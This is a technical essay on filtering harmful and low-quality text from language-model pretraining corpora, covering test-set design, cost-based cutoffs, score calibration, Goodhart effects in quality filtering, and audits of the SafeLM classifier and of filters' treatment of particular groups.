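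The study also used WMDP's questions to supply the harmful documents for testing the classifiers, and used accuracy on them to judge whether filtering had worked. MMLU's science questions had the same two roles for harmless material. If WMDP leaves out some kind of dangerous knowledge, neither stage would reveal that the filter misses it. A classifier that recognised only WMDP's topics could pass the document test and lower the benchmark score while leaving other dangerous material in the corpus.

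WMDP results also helped the researchers choose among three filters at several cutoffs, and they then reported the WMDP result of the one they picked. This is regressional Goodhart in the experiment itself, since the chosen filter's result may be partly due to luck. With margins of 0.4 points, the inflation is probably small compared with a drop of 2.9 points, but a second benchmark that played no part in the choice would have resolved the doubt.

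The overlap makes the failure of the two-step filter more informative. The test documents covered exactly the same subjects as the final evaluation, so a mismatch of topics cannot explain why the test ranked the classifiers wrongly. The form of the documents is therefore a likely cause, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation.

They also read samples of the real documents that their classifier had flagged in the corpus, and found that these matched the CBRN information they wanted to remove. This suggests good precision but gives no evidence about recall, because the samples excluded any harmful documents that the classifier had missed.

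### Building a test set from the corpus

A sound test set starts with documents from the corpus to be filtered, in the same form that the filter will process. If only 0.1% of those documents are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful ones, too few to measure recall reliably. Developers can find more by sampling heavily from high-scoring documents and then weighting each labelled document by the number of corpus documents it represents.

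When the sample is weighted, one or two labels can change estimated recall a lot. Suppose that a filter flags 20,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000, and experts label 1,000 flagged documents and 1,000 unflagged ones. Each flagged document in the sample represents 20 documents in the corpus, and each unflagged one represents 980. If 300 of the flagged documents are harmful, the filter has caught about 6,000 harmful documents. Estimated recall is then 100% if the unflagged sample contains no harmful documents, 86% if it contains one, and 75% if it contains two. To get a stable estimate, developers need to label many more unflagged documents. They can look for likely harmful ones with a method that does not depend on the classifier, such as a keyword list or a search for text similar to known harmful pages, as long as they record how likely each document was to enter the sample.

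The harmless half of the test set should include documents that are close to the target property without having it. For a CBRN filter, these might be toxicology reviews, chemical safety sheets, accident reports and histories of arms control. Textbook-style answers to MMLU questions share the subject matter but cover little of this range. These documents also need their own false-positive rate, since a filter can remove half of them and still have a low false-positive rate overall.

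Close neighbours can also differ only in form. The rewriting method of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz is an easy way to test whether form affects the score, because a page and its rewrite should score nearly the same if they contain the same information. For a harm filter, developers could rewrite a blunt set of instructions as a dry journal article and see whether the classifier still flags it. These pairs are synthetic, so they are better for finding a particular weakness than for estimating error rates on the corpus.

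Subject experts should label the examples. The danger of a laboratory protocol may depend on whether it supplies a step that is otherwise hard to get right, and a layperson, or a language model with a one-page prompt, may not be able to tell. Several experts should label each document independently, since their disagreements show where the target property itself is unclear.

Experts also need a rule for labelling documents that mix harmful and ordinary text. In the medical filtering experiments, about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. If harmful passages are scattered through ordinary text in a similar way, two experts can agree about which sentences in a document are harmful and still label it differently, unless the developers have decided how much harmful text makes a document harmful.

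## Setting the cutoff

Once developers have tested a classifier, they have to choose the score at which the filter starts removing documents. The best choice depends on how often documents with a given score are harmful, and on how much worse it is to miss a harmful document than to lose a harmless one. Most of the usual methods leave out at least one of these factors.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a document is harmful, given its score. Let $c_{\text{miss}}$ be the extra cost of keeping a harmful document instead of removing it, and $c_{\text{loss}}$ the extra cost of removing a harmless document instead of keeping it. Removing the document has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{loss}}$, and keeping it has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Removal is therefore cheaper when

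$$p > \frac{c_{\text{loss}}}{c_{\text{loss}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives that the best cutoff for any choice between two classes depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. If missing a harmful document is 99 times as bad as losing a harmless one, the filter should remove everything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though most of what it removes near the cutoff will be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate. So low precision alone doesn't show that a cutoff is wrong.

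The costs should be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the published costs for a well-known set of loan applications because they assign a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Similarly, a removed document contributes nothing to training, whether or not it was harmful. If a weapons manual also teaches some useful chemistry, developers should subtract the value of that chemistry from $c_{\text{miss}}$.

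How much an error matters also depends on the document. Missing a synthesis route for a nerve agent is worse than missing a crude insult, and losing a rare toxicology textbook is worse than losing another product page, so a filter that covers several kinds of harm may need several cutoffs. The rule also assumes that the damage from errors adds up document by document, which is doubtful for hazardous knowledge. If 50 pages give the same recipe and the filter removes 49 of them, the model may still learn the recipe.

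### Correcting a score for the base rate

The cost rule requires a calibrated harm score, meaning that 20% of the documents that score 0.2 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Many classifiers are not calibrated, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that their probabilities are often over-confident.

A classifier can also be calibrated on its training set but badly miscalibrated on the corpus. Harmful documents are rare, so developers often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier for balanced data needs correcting when one class makes up 80% of the new data. Harm filters face a much larger change in class balance, because harmful documents make up far less than 20% of the corpus.

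Elkan proves a formula for the correction, which is easiest to read in terms of odds. If $s$ is the calibrated score, $b$ is the harmful share of the training set and $\pi$ is the base rate in the corpus, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With balanced training classes, $b$ is one half and the middle factor is 1. A score of 0.95 gives odds of 19 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the last factor is 1/999, so the corrected odds are 19/999 and the probability is about 1.9%.

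| Score on balanced classes | Probability at a 1% base rate | Probability at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

A high cutoff may therefore be less strict than it looks. If Anthropic's classifier were calibrated on balanced classes and 0.1% of documents were harmful, a document scoring at its cutoff of 0.939 would have about a 1.5% chance of being harmful. At the usual default of 0.5, the chance would be 0.1%. By the cost rule, developers who keep that default would be implicitly judging that missing a harmful document is 999 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

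The correction assumes that the training set and the corpus differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless documents, so each class must contain the same kinds of documents in both. This assumption fails when the harmful training examples are synthetic exam answers and the corpus contains patents and forum threads, and adjusting the base rate cannot correct for that difference.

Developers can instead measure the probabilities by labelling corpus documents in each band of scores and counting how many are harmful. Elkan recommends something similar for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be too extreme although they usually rank examples correctly. If the ranking is correct, developers only need to find the score at which the measured frequency reaches the target probability. But at low probabilities this takes many labels. If 1% of the documents in a band are harmful,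 a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten harmful ones, and the count will often be off by three in either direction.

### Cutoffs set by F1, recall or share removed

Many developers never estimate how bad each kind of error would be. They often choose the cutoff with the highest F1, which equals twice the number of correctly flagged documents divided by the sum of all flagged and all harmful documents. Flagging one more document with probability $p$ of being harmful adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that the best cutoff for calibrated probabilities is therefore half the best achievable F1.

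Choosing the cutoff that maximises F1 ties it to the quality of the classifier, when it should depend on how much harm a missed document does. A classifier with a best F1 of 0.9 gets a cutoff of 0.45, which treats missing a harmful document as only 1.2 times as bad as removing a harmless one. A worse classifier gets a lower cutoff. Lipton and colleagues find that a completely uninformative classifier maximises F1 by flagging every example, so a corpus filter set this way would remove every document.

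An invented example shows how much the cutoffs set by the usual rules can differ. A corpus has 1,000,000 documents, 1,000 of them harmful. The classifier computes one signal for each document. Within each class, the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for harmless documents and 3 for harmful ones. The classifier converts this signal into a score that is perfectly calibrated for balanced classes. Its AUROC is 0.98, which is good.

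| Rule | Cutoff | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Harmless documents one miss is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.996 | 360 | 400 | 4 |
| Remove 1% of documents | 0.93 | 740 | 9,300 | 77 |
| Cost rule, with a ratio of 99 | 0.91 | 770 | 11,600 | 99 |
| Default cutoff of 0.5 | 0.50 | 930 | 66,700 | 999 |
| 95% recall | 0.39 | 950 | 87,600 | 1,500 |

The last column gives the ratio at which each cutoff would be optimal, meaning how many times as bad it is to keep a harmful document as to remove a harmless one. Maximising F1 leaves nearly two thirds of the harmful documents in the corpus, which makes sense only if the ratio is about four. That ratio seems far too low for weapons information.

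A recall target prioritizes removing harmful text, but it doesn't limit how much harmless text is removed with it. Moving from the default cutoff to 95% recall removes about 17 more harmful documents and about 21,000 more harmless ones. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, so a figure measured on balanced classes carries over to the corpus if the kinds of harmful text are the same. The target also relies on an accurate recall estimate, which one or two labels can shift by many points when harmful text is rare.

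Removing a fixed share of the text requires no labels, and developers know exactly how much will be left. This suits quality filters, which usually only need to rank documents, but it is arbitrary for harm filters. If 0.1% of documents are harmful and a filter removes 5% of documents, at least 98% of those it removes are harmless, however good the classifier is. The filter would remove the same share of a crawl that contained no harmful documents.

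### GPT-3's random cutoff

OpenAI used a softer cutoff for GPT-3, as described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It trained a classifier to distinguish curated collections, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw Common Crawl. It then drew a random number for each document and kept the document if the number was greater than one minus its score. The paper reports that filtering reduced 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original.

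The paper's appendix gives the code for this draw, which calls the Pareto function of NumPy, a Python library, with a parameter $\alpha = 9$. Despite its name, the function uses a shifted Pareto distribution that starts at 0 and has density $\alpha/(x+1)^{\alpha+1}$. The probability that a draw exceeds $x$ is therefore $(1+x)^{-\alpha}$. Substituting $x = 1-s$ gives

$$P(\text{keep} \mid s) = (2-s)^{-\alpha}.$$

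(An ordinary Pareto distribution starts at 1, so every draw would pass and the filter would keep everything.)

| Score | Probability of keeping, $\alpha = 9$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

The researchers wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were unlike the curated collections. They chose $\alpha$ to match the distribution of their classifier's scores on WebText, one of those collections. Low-scoring pages can be so numerous that many get through even with a keep probability of 0.2%. If 95% of a crawl scored 0, 4% scored 0.5 and 1% scored 0.9, the pages that scored 0 would make up 26% of the kept corpus.

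GPT-3's random rule gives some protection against the classifier's mistakes. A hard cutoff can eliminate a kind of text completely if the classifier always scores it low, whereas under GPT-3's rule no document is more than 512 times as likely to survive as any other. For the same share of text kept, the random rule also changes the corpus less, as measured by KL divergence from the original. It is a poor fit for harm filters, though, because applied to a harm score in reverse, it would keep one in 512 of the documents scored as most dangerous.

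### A stricter filter that made models worse

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, by Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI, appears to be the first paper to explicitly attribute a failure of corpus filtering to Goodhart's law. Gao scored Common Crawl pages with a classifier trained to distinguish them from OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText, then filtered them using GPT-3's random rule with six values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 8. The filters discarded 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% and 93% of documents.

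Stricter filters normally leave less text, which could by itself harm a model. Gao avoided this by running the stricter filters over more raw text until each had produced 40 gigabytes. He then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets, all with the same architecture and number of training steps, and tested them on 13 tasks without further training. The tasks included common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension, science questions and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

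As the filter discarded more data, average accuracy rose and then fell. Several tasks stayed near chance or were too noisy to show a trend. Most of the others followed the same pattern, and on almost every task a looser filter did better than the strictest one. Accuracy peaked at different points on different tasks, and it dropped especially suddenly on PubmedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

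This is decent evidence that a quality filter can be too strict even when text is plentiful. The error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs on the same data. The experiment also used a single classifier, and Gao does not expect the exact turning points to hold for other classifiers or tasks. GPT-3's filter discarded about 98.7%, more than any of Gao's, but these results don't show whether that was too much for a model over a hundred times larger.

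### Whether noise alone can cause a decline

Gao attributed the fall to regressional Goodhart. The earlier model, in which the score is quality plus independent normal noise of equal variance, can test this. If the filter keeps the top fraction $k$ of documents, their mean quality, in standard deviations above the corpus average, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid A] = \rho\,\frac{\varphi(z_k)}{k}.$$

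Here $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, $z_k$ is the value with a fraction $k$ of the standard normal distribution above it, and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Equal variances give $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. For the top 10%, $\varphi(z_k)/k$ is 1.755 and mean quality is 1.24. For the top 1%, the corresponding values are 2.665 and 1.88.

Being ten times as selective therefore raises mean quality by only 0.64 standard deviations. A noisier classifier has a smaller $\rho$, which lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. With hard cutoffs at Gao's 41%, 76% and 93% discarded, the model predicts mean quality of 0.47, 0.92 and 1.36. His random cutoff would change these figures, but predicted quality would still rise with $\alpha$, since a larger $\alpha$ always shifts the kept documents towards higher scores.

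That leaves heavy-tailed error as a candidate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a true value $V$ and an independent error $X$, and ask what happens to the average of $V$ when $X + V$ must exceed a threshold. A corpus filter does exactly this if $V$ is a document's quality. They prove two results about raising the threshold without limit:

- If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average of $V$ falls back to what it was with no selection.
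- If the error has a sufficiently light tail, as normal noise does, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average of $V$ grows without bound.

The first result holds because, when errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score almost always comes from one huge error, which provides no information about quality. As the cutoff rises, the average quality of the kept text therefore returns to that of the unfiltered text, so any improvement at lower cutoffs is eventually lost.

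It's less clear that this happens soon enough to explain Gao's results. As a rough model of a heavy tail, suppose that some junk pages of average quality score higher than everything else, and that the remaining scores have normal noise. As the share of pages discarded rises from 76% to 93%, the mean quality of the kept pages still rises from 0.89 to 1.20 if junk makes up 1% of the corpus, but falls from 0.78 to 0.46 if junk makes up 5%. The explanation works only if a fairly large share of pages fool the classifier completely, and Gao did not look for such pages.

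Rescaling the score to between 0 and 1 would not help either. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding a reward can prevent the problem when developers train a model to maximise it, but a filter uses only the order of the documents, which rescaling doesn't change.

Light-tailed errors can also cause a decline if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Documents within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. When the filter keeps 50% of documents, the mean quality of those kept is 0.56. It rises to 0.74 at 37%, then falls to 0.57 at 14% and 0.32 at 1.8%. The strict filter keeps mostly mediocre documents because only they can score far above their quality.

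(Kwa and colleagues state that mean quality in this example tends to 0 at extreme thresholds. A direct calculation gives 1, since the mediocre documents that pass are increasingly those at the top of the mediocre range. The point survives, because quality has a ceiling that independent normal errors would not impose.)

Dependent errors are probably the better explanation of the two. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two reward models, which are classifiers used in a later stage of training, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed. They concluded that dependence between error and value probably explains why heavy optimisation of such scores made answers worse in earlier experiments. A corpus classifier is a different kind of model, but it could plausibly make similar errors on web pages. Mediocre pages written to attract search traffic may borrow the vocabulary of good articles,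 while few excellent pages gain anything from doing so.

### Lost coverage

All of these models treat the value of a corpus as the average quality of its documents, but a language model also needs varied training data. If a filter removes nearly all fiction, the model may get worse at predicting stories even if every remaining page is excellent. A filter can exclude fiction even if its scores have no random error. A classifier trained to recognise OpenWebText2 ranks pages by likelihood ratio, so it gives low scores to any kind of text that is rare in OpenWebText2.

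Gao tested for this with a second classifier, which distinguished BookCorpus2, a collection of books, from an OpenWebText collection. If the filter selected for general quality, the share of book-like documents should have risen as the filter became stricter, since junk pages look nothing like books. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling PubMed abstracts followed a similar pattern but dropped earlier. Both shares fell before performance declined on the related tasks, LAMBADA and PubmedQA.

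The test is suggestive, but the second classifier measured whether a document was more like a book than like OpenWebText, and the filter was selecting documents that resembled OpenWebText. The book-like share would therefore probably have fallen somewhat even if the filter had removed no fiction. Counting books and medical abstracts directly would have been a better test. Still, lost coverage explains why different tasks peaked at different cutoffs, which a single scale of document quality does not.

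If the filter is removing whole kinds of text, discounting the scores is not enough. The developer has to loosen the cutoff, set separate cutoffs for different kinds of document, or retrain the classifier on a broader set of good examples.

### Why the best quality cutoff loosens with compute

Gao held the amount of text constant. In practice the supply of text is limited, and a strict filter forces developers to train on less text or repeat what they have. Mohri and colleagues examined this case by comparing Common Crawl with its five filtered versions. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and varied the number of training steps over a wide range, often repeating the same text many times. For each dataset they looked for the lowest achievable loss, regardless of compute, on three other collections: general web text, educational pages and synthetic textbook-style text.

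On the pool of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text eventually outperformed the filtered text for models with 330 million parameters or more, and it did so earlier for larger models. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so scarcity alone could have explained its poor results. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave it 100 million tokens, more than the next strictest filter had, but the unfiltered pool and the looser filters still did better.

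Larger pools need much more training before the filter stops helping. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten passes over 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger took roughly 150 times as many training tokens. For an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool.

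The researchers used these results to estimate how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text, given a crawl of 240 trillion tokens. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and another assumed four passes over the data, and both were about $10^{30}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The exact number is very uncertain because the estimates extrapolate by a factor of 24,000 from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. These results suggest that, for now, developers with more compute should use looser quality filters, but that few or none should drop them.

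Large models seem to tolerate junk because they can learn from it without confusing it with better text. Mohri and colleagues added extra web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times the size of the original pool. Any amount of scrambled text made the smallest model worse. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except at the largest amount, where it had not caught up by the end of training. The words that appear together on a scrambled page still carry some information about which topics are related.

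The researchers expect false text to have a different effect, because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that it is. They had a language model check web documents that matched questions in four subjects, and found that documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. They also show, in a simple mathematical model, that filtering improves an answer only if it removes a larger share of the relevant wrong examples than of the relevant right ones. A very strict filter can fail this test because of the coverage problem, since it may remove nearly everything relevant to a question.

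These results give developers little reason to loosen a harm filter. The experiments measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and correct instructions for making a nerve agent may well improve that. Those instructions are harmful because the model can learn them. If larger models learn more from scarce and messy data, they will probably also learn more from the harmful documents that a filter misses, and they may be better able to help someone act on them. Under the cost rule, more compute lowers $c_{\text{miss}}$ for a junk page but raises it for a dangerous one, so the harm cutoff should become stricter.

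Loosening a harm filter also brings less benefit. RefinedWeb's rules discard most of Common Crawl, while a harm filter might remove a few percent, so relaxing it does little to relieve a shortage of text. Specialised material such as toxicology is an exception, because if a larger model could learn more from this text, it would also lose more when the text is wrongly removed. Mohri and colleagues also cite work arguing that models trained on toxic text form better representations of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. That might justify a looser cutoff for insults and slurs, which the model will encounter anyway, but it's a weak argument for keeping weapons instructions that the developers never want the model to learn.

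## Checking the removed text for harmless documents

A strict harm cutoff removes harmless documents along with harmful ones, and the scores don't show which are which. Developers can audit the filter by sampling the removed text, relabeling the sample with a more reliable method, and counting the mistakes. Low precision is normal when harmful text is rare, so the audit is more useful for showing which kinds of harmless text the filter removes than for counting mistakes. The kinds matter because losing some of them affects a model much more than losing others.

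### Sampling and relabelling

Removed documents often cluster just past the cutoff, so a simple random sample may contain few of the highest-scoring ones. Developers should therefore sample each score band separately, and also sample by categories such as subject, source and format. A random sample of 300 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a given kind of text that makes up 1% of what the filter removed, but it can easily miss rarer kinds.

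Whoever relabels the sample should not see the score or know whether the filter removed the document. A person who knows that a classifier rated a page severe will probably look harder for something wrong with it. Mixing in some kept documents helps, because the labeller then cannot assume that the classifier flagged every document in the sample.

The developers then calculate precision for each band. If band $b$ contains a share $w_b$ of the removed documents, and a fraction $p_b$ of the sample from that band is truly harmful, the estimated precision of the whole filter is

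$$\text{precision} = \sum_b w_b\, p_b.$$

The weights matter when equal-sized samples come from bands of different sizes. Suppose 90% of the removed documents are in a lower band with 5% precision, and 10% are in an upper band with 65% precision. Pooling two equal samples would give an estimate of 35%, but the filter's actual precision is 11%.

The separate figures also show whether a different cutoff would help. In this example, raising the cutoff to the bottom of the upper band would restore a lot of harmless text, but also some harmful text. If precision were equally low in both bands, a higher cutoff would restore harmful and harmless text in the same proportion as the filter had removed them, and the developers would need a better classifier.

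Finally, someone should read the wrongly removed documents, because many of them may have been removed for the same reason. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier that labels web pages as safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm. Most of its false positives were what the paper calls "reporting" pages, presumably pages that describe harm without promoting it. If certain words seem to be causing the errors, developers can test this by replacing those words in the wrongly removed documents and scoring them again. A large fall in the scores would mean that documents outside the sample with the same words are also at risk of wrongful removal.

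### The SafeLM audit

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports an audit of this kind for the SafeLM classifier. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained that classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 to rate documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* applied it to Dolma 3, a public pretraining corpus, and treated documents at level 3 or above as harmful. These made up 4.7% of the distinct documents. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger language model, then relabelled 975 documents from level 5 and 1,000 from levels 3 and 4.

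| Classifier's level | Share of corpus | Share of flagged documents | Given a lower level by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (moderate) | 2.7% | 57% | 85% |
| 4 (significant) | 1.0% | 21% | 98% |
| 5 (severe) | 1.0% | 21% | 97.3% |

Claude confirmed only 2.7% of the level-5 documents as severe, about 26 of them, and rated 61% benign (level 0 or 1). Since level 5 covers 1.0% of the corpus, its confirmed severe documents make up about 0.027% of the corpus, or one in 3,700. With so few confirmed cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.018% and 0.039%. Mislabeling about 1% of ordinary documents as severe is enough to produce this result, so the classifier need not be wildly inaccurate.

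These numbers also give a range for the filter's overall precision. A downgraded document can still count as harmful, because one that falls from level 4 to level 3 still meets the cutoff. Precision would be about 10% if every downgraded document fell below level 3, and about 38% if as many as possible stayed at 3 or above. By Claude's labels, the filter would therefore wrongly remove between 2.9% and 4.2% of the corpus.

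Raising the cutoff to level 5 would not solve the problem. Claude reclassified only 3 of the 1,000 documents from levels 3 and 4 as severe, and the paper concludes that the classifier rarely underestimates severity within the flagged text. But those two levels contain nearly four times as many documents as level 5. If the sample had the same mix of levels 3 and 4 as the corpus, severe text in those levels makes up about 0.011% of the corpus, which is more than a quarter of all the severe text above the current cutoff. This estimate is very rough because it rests on three documents.

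The typical false positives were WHOIS pages (public records of who registered a web domain), lists of piracy keywords, spam written for search engines, safety data sheets and source code. The paper does not explain why the classifier scored them so high. They may contain alarming words used in a harmless way. WHOIS records usually list an "abuse" contact, programmers "kill" processes, and safety data sheets must state how a chemical can injure people. Alternatively, the 10,000 training examples may have included little text in these formats, so the classifier's scores for them were unreliable. The editing test could help distinguish the two explanations, since changing the vocabulary would have little effect on the score if the unfamiliar format were the cause.

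The second labeller was also a model, and the paper does not report any human check of its labels. Claude may have applied the six-level scale more strictly than GPT-4 did. That could explain many one-level downgrades, but is unlikely to explain the 61% of "severe" documents that Claude rated 0 or 1. The description of the audit also does not specify whether Claude saw the original levels.

Some downgrading is expected, because a document at level 5 can only stay there or move down, and regressional Goodhart affects any group of documents chosen for high scores. The downgrades show that high scores are unreliable, but not that the classifier overrates documents in general. Testing for general overrating would require a sample from all six levels, and the researchers sampled nothing below level 3. For the same reason, the audit measures precision but cannot estimate how much harmful text the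 filter missed.

The same paper reports a more careful audit of different labels, from a published collection of moral dilemmas in which a model had tagged possible actions as deceptive, power-seeking and so on. The researchers suspected errors, so they had two independent Claude Opus 4.8 reviewers check all 12,130 tags. The reviewers found 42.8% correct, 40.4% borderline and 16.8% wrong. With only two options, the error rate could have been anywhere from 17% to 57%, depending on how the reviewers treated the borderline cases. An audit of removed text needs a borderline category for the same reason.

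### A filtered model that was no safer

The researchers kept the cutoff at level 3 even though they knew precision was low. Their main method inserts a short comment into each flagged document instead of removing it. In the comment, an imagined assistant reflects on the document in light of a written set of values. A false positive does little harm here, since the model just reads a comment on a harmless page, while a missed document gets no comment. A low cutoff makes sense for this purpose because it misses fewer documents, even though it flags more harmless ones.

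The researchers used the same cutoff for a comparison model called "Filtered", though, where every false positive removes harmless text from training. The flagged documents stayed in that model's training data so that its batches matched those of the unfiltered model, but the researchers excluded them from the training loss, so the model never learned to predict them. In effect, it trained on about 5.5% fewer tokens, with nothing to replace them.

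The Filtered and unfiltered models were much the same after identical further training as assistants. One test asked them to pick which of four actions follows the written values. With 1.7 billion parameters, the Filtered model scored 30% and the unfiltered model 26%, where guessing gives 25%. With 3 billion parameters, both models' priorities matched the written values less often than chance. The *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* researchers, commenting on an early version of the work, wrote that the Filtered model was "not significantly safer" than the unfiltered one.

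The false positives can't explain this result, since they barely change how much of the remaining text is harmful. A reader of the early version suggested that the filter was missing a lot of harmful text. The researchers replied that it catches a large majority of toxic data, but they didn't test that in their later audit, which sampled only flagged documents. The assistant training may also have hidden a real difference, or toxic web pages may have little to do with whether a model follows harmful requests.

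The researchers distinguish filtering for general toxicity from filtering for specific capabilities, and they regard the latter as clearly useful. Their result is therefore weak evidence about CBRN filters, which are meant to keep the model from learning particular facts.

### Text about particular groups of people

The SafeLM errors mostly involved format and subject. Other filters make errors on text about certain groups of people. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four pretraining filters and three guardrails, classifiers that check a deployed model's inputs and outputs. The filters are two word lists, HateBase (slurs) and Shutterstock (sexual terms), and two classifiers, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a language model further trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

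The researchers took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and extracted sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences. Two linguistics students labelled 500 sentences by hand. The researchers asked them whether they would remove each sentence, and what harm could follow from keeping it or from removing it, rather than whether it was toxic.

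The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. Only one of the four filters, Dolma's classifier, flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape the skin of a wart to examine it. One student wanted to keep it because people with the condition would otherwise lose health information. The most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76 sentences, was that it contained practical information like this.

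These percentages are not estimates of error rates in a real corpus, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and at least one system must be wrong about each of those. The two students could also choose to keep a sentence that was somewhat harmful but worth having. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.46. They were especially divided over adverts for sex work, marking 41 such sentences for removal because the adverts treat sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible.

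The audit also compares how often each system flagged sentences about different groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
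| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

In Stranisci and colleagues' results, the three guardrails and the Shutterstock list flag transgender people, women and Central Americans more often, but the other three filters show little difference or flag these groups less. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that all of the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often.

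The absolute rates are hard to interpret. According to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are far higher than the rates in ordinary web text would be. But in that case the four filters' rates for men should add up to at least 100%, and they add up to only 77%. The set of sentences the researchers used must differ somehow from their description of it.

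A filter can also flag sentences about one group more often without making more errors about that group. Web sentences that mention women or transgender people may come from pornography and escort adverts more often than sentences about men do, and a filter for sexual content is supposed to flag that material. The 99.3% flag rate for Central Americans could come from one advert copied across many sites. To show that a filter treats groups unequally, an audit has to compare false-positive rates across groups, using only sentences that people have judged harmless. The paper does not break down its 500 hand-labelled sentences in this way.

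Two of the guardrails agreed moderately well with the Shutterstock list (kappa of about 0.5), although the list ignores context and the guardrails are language models with 8 billion parameters. If a developer had used Qwen3Guard to check the list's decisions, it would have confirmed nearly all of the flagged Central American sentences, whether or not they were harmful. A model can therefore be a poor check on a filter if it reacts to the same words. In the SafeLM audit, Claude clearly did not just repeat the classifier's verdicts, but it could still have shared some of the classifier's mistakes, in which case true precision would be even lower.

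Dodge and colleagues found these problems in 2021 when they examined the blocklist behind C4, an earlier corpus made from Common Crawl. According to Stranisci and colleagues, the 2021 study found that blocklists of this kind remove non-pornographic text by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts and identities. The 2026 audit's Shutterstock list is the one that C4 used, so the audit's results partly repeat the older finding. Also in 2021, Xu and colleagues showed that filtering out identity terms can make a model work less well for the people those terms describe.

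Dialect causes similar errors. Some queer writers use former slurs as friendly names for themselves, and a classifier that has mostly seen those words in abuse will score such text as abusive. Dorn and colleagues reported in 2024 that harm detectors perform worse on text written by the communities they are meant to protect. Word lists and classifiers have changed since the earliest of these studies, but the cause is much the same, because the filter flags words that are common in harmful text but also in harmless text by or about a particular group.

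### When false positives are cheap

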